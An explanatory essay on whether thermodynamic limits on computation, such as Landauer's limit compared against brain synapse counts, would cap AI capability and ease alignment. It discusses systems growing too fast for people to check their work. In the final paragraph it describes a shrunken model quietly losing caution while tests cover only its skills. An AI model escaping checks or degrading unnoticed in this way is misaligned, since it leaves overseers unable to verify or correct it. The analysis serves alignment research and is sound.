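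The thermodynamic limit on computation is very high. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each passes on ten signals a second and each signal counts as five bits, the brain handles about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. Landauer's limit would allow a machine running on the brain's 20 watts to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, more than a million times as many. At that limit, a one-gigawatt data centre could match the synaptic activity of about 70 trillion brains, nearly 9,000 times the human population. These comparisons are crude because nobody knows how many bit operations are equivalent to a synapse's activity. Reversible computing could also raise the limit further.

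Hardware could exceed human scale while still far below this ceiling. At 10¹² floating-point operations per joule, present hardware drawing a gigawatt performs 10²¹ operations per second, about as many as the synaptic signals in a million brains. More operations don't automatically mean more intelligence, but a shortage of operations is unlikely to keep AI systems at a human level.

A ceiling on capability would make alignment easier if it lay below the point where people can no longer check a system's work, but a ceiling far above that point would help little. In checkers, no program can improve on perfect play, but that limit doesn't help a person who keeps losing to one. In principle, that person could always draw by playing perfectly too, but people and institutions can't play perfectly against a much faster system.

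A distant ceiling would still help somewhat, because developers would need methods that work only up to some finite level of capability and wouldn't have to meet Yao's requirement of zero error in the limit. It might also slow progress as hardware approached it, giving people more time for alignment work. But at the current rate of improvement, chips are decades from Landauer's limit, and the hardest alignment problems would probably arise before chips reach it.

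Physical limits also do not determine whether capability or alignment suffers first when resources run short. If developers shrink a model to fit on a phone, it may lose some of its knowledge, some of its caution, or both. The model's values may need only a small share of the memory, but training will preserve them only if developers design it to reward them. A team that tests only the smaller model's skills might not notice that the model has become less cautious.
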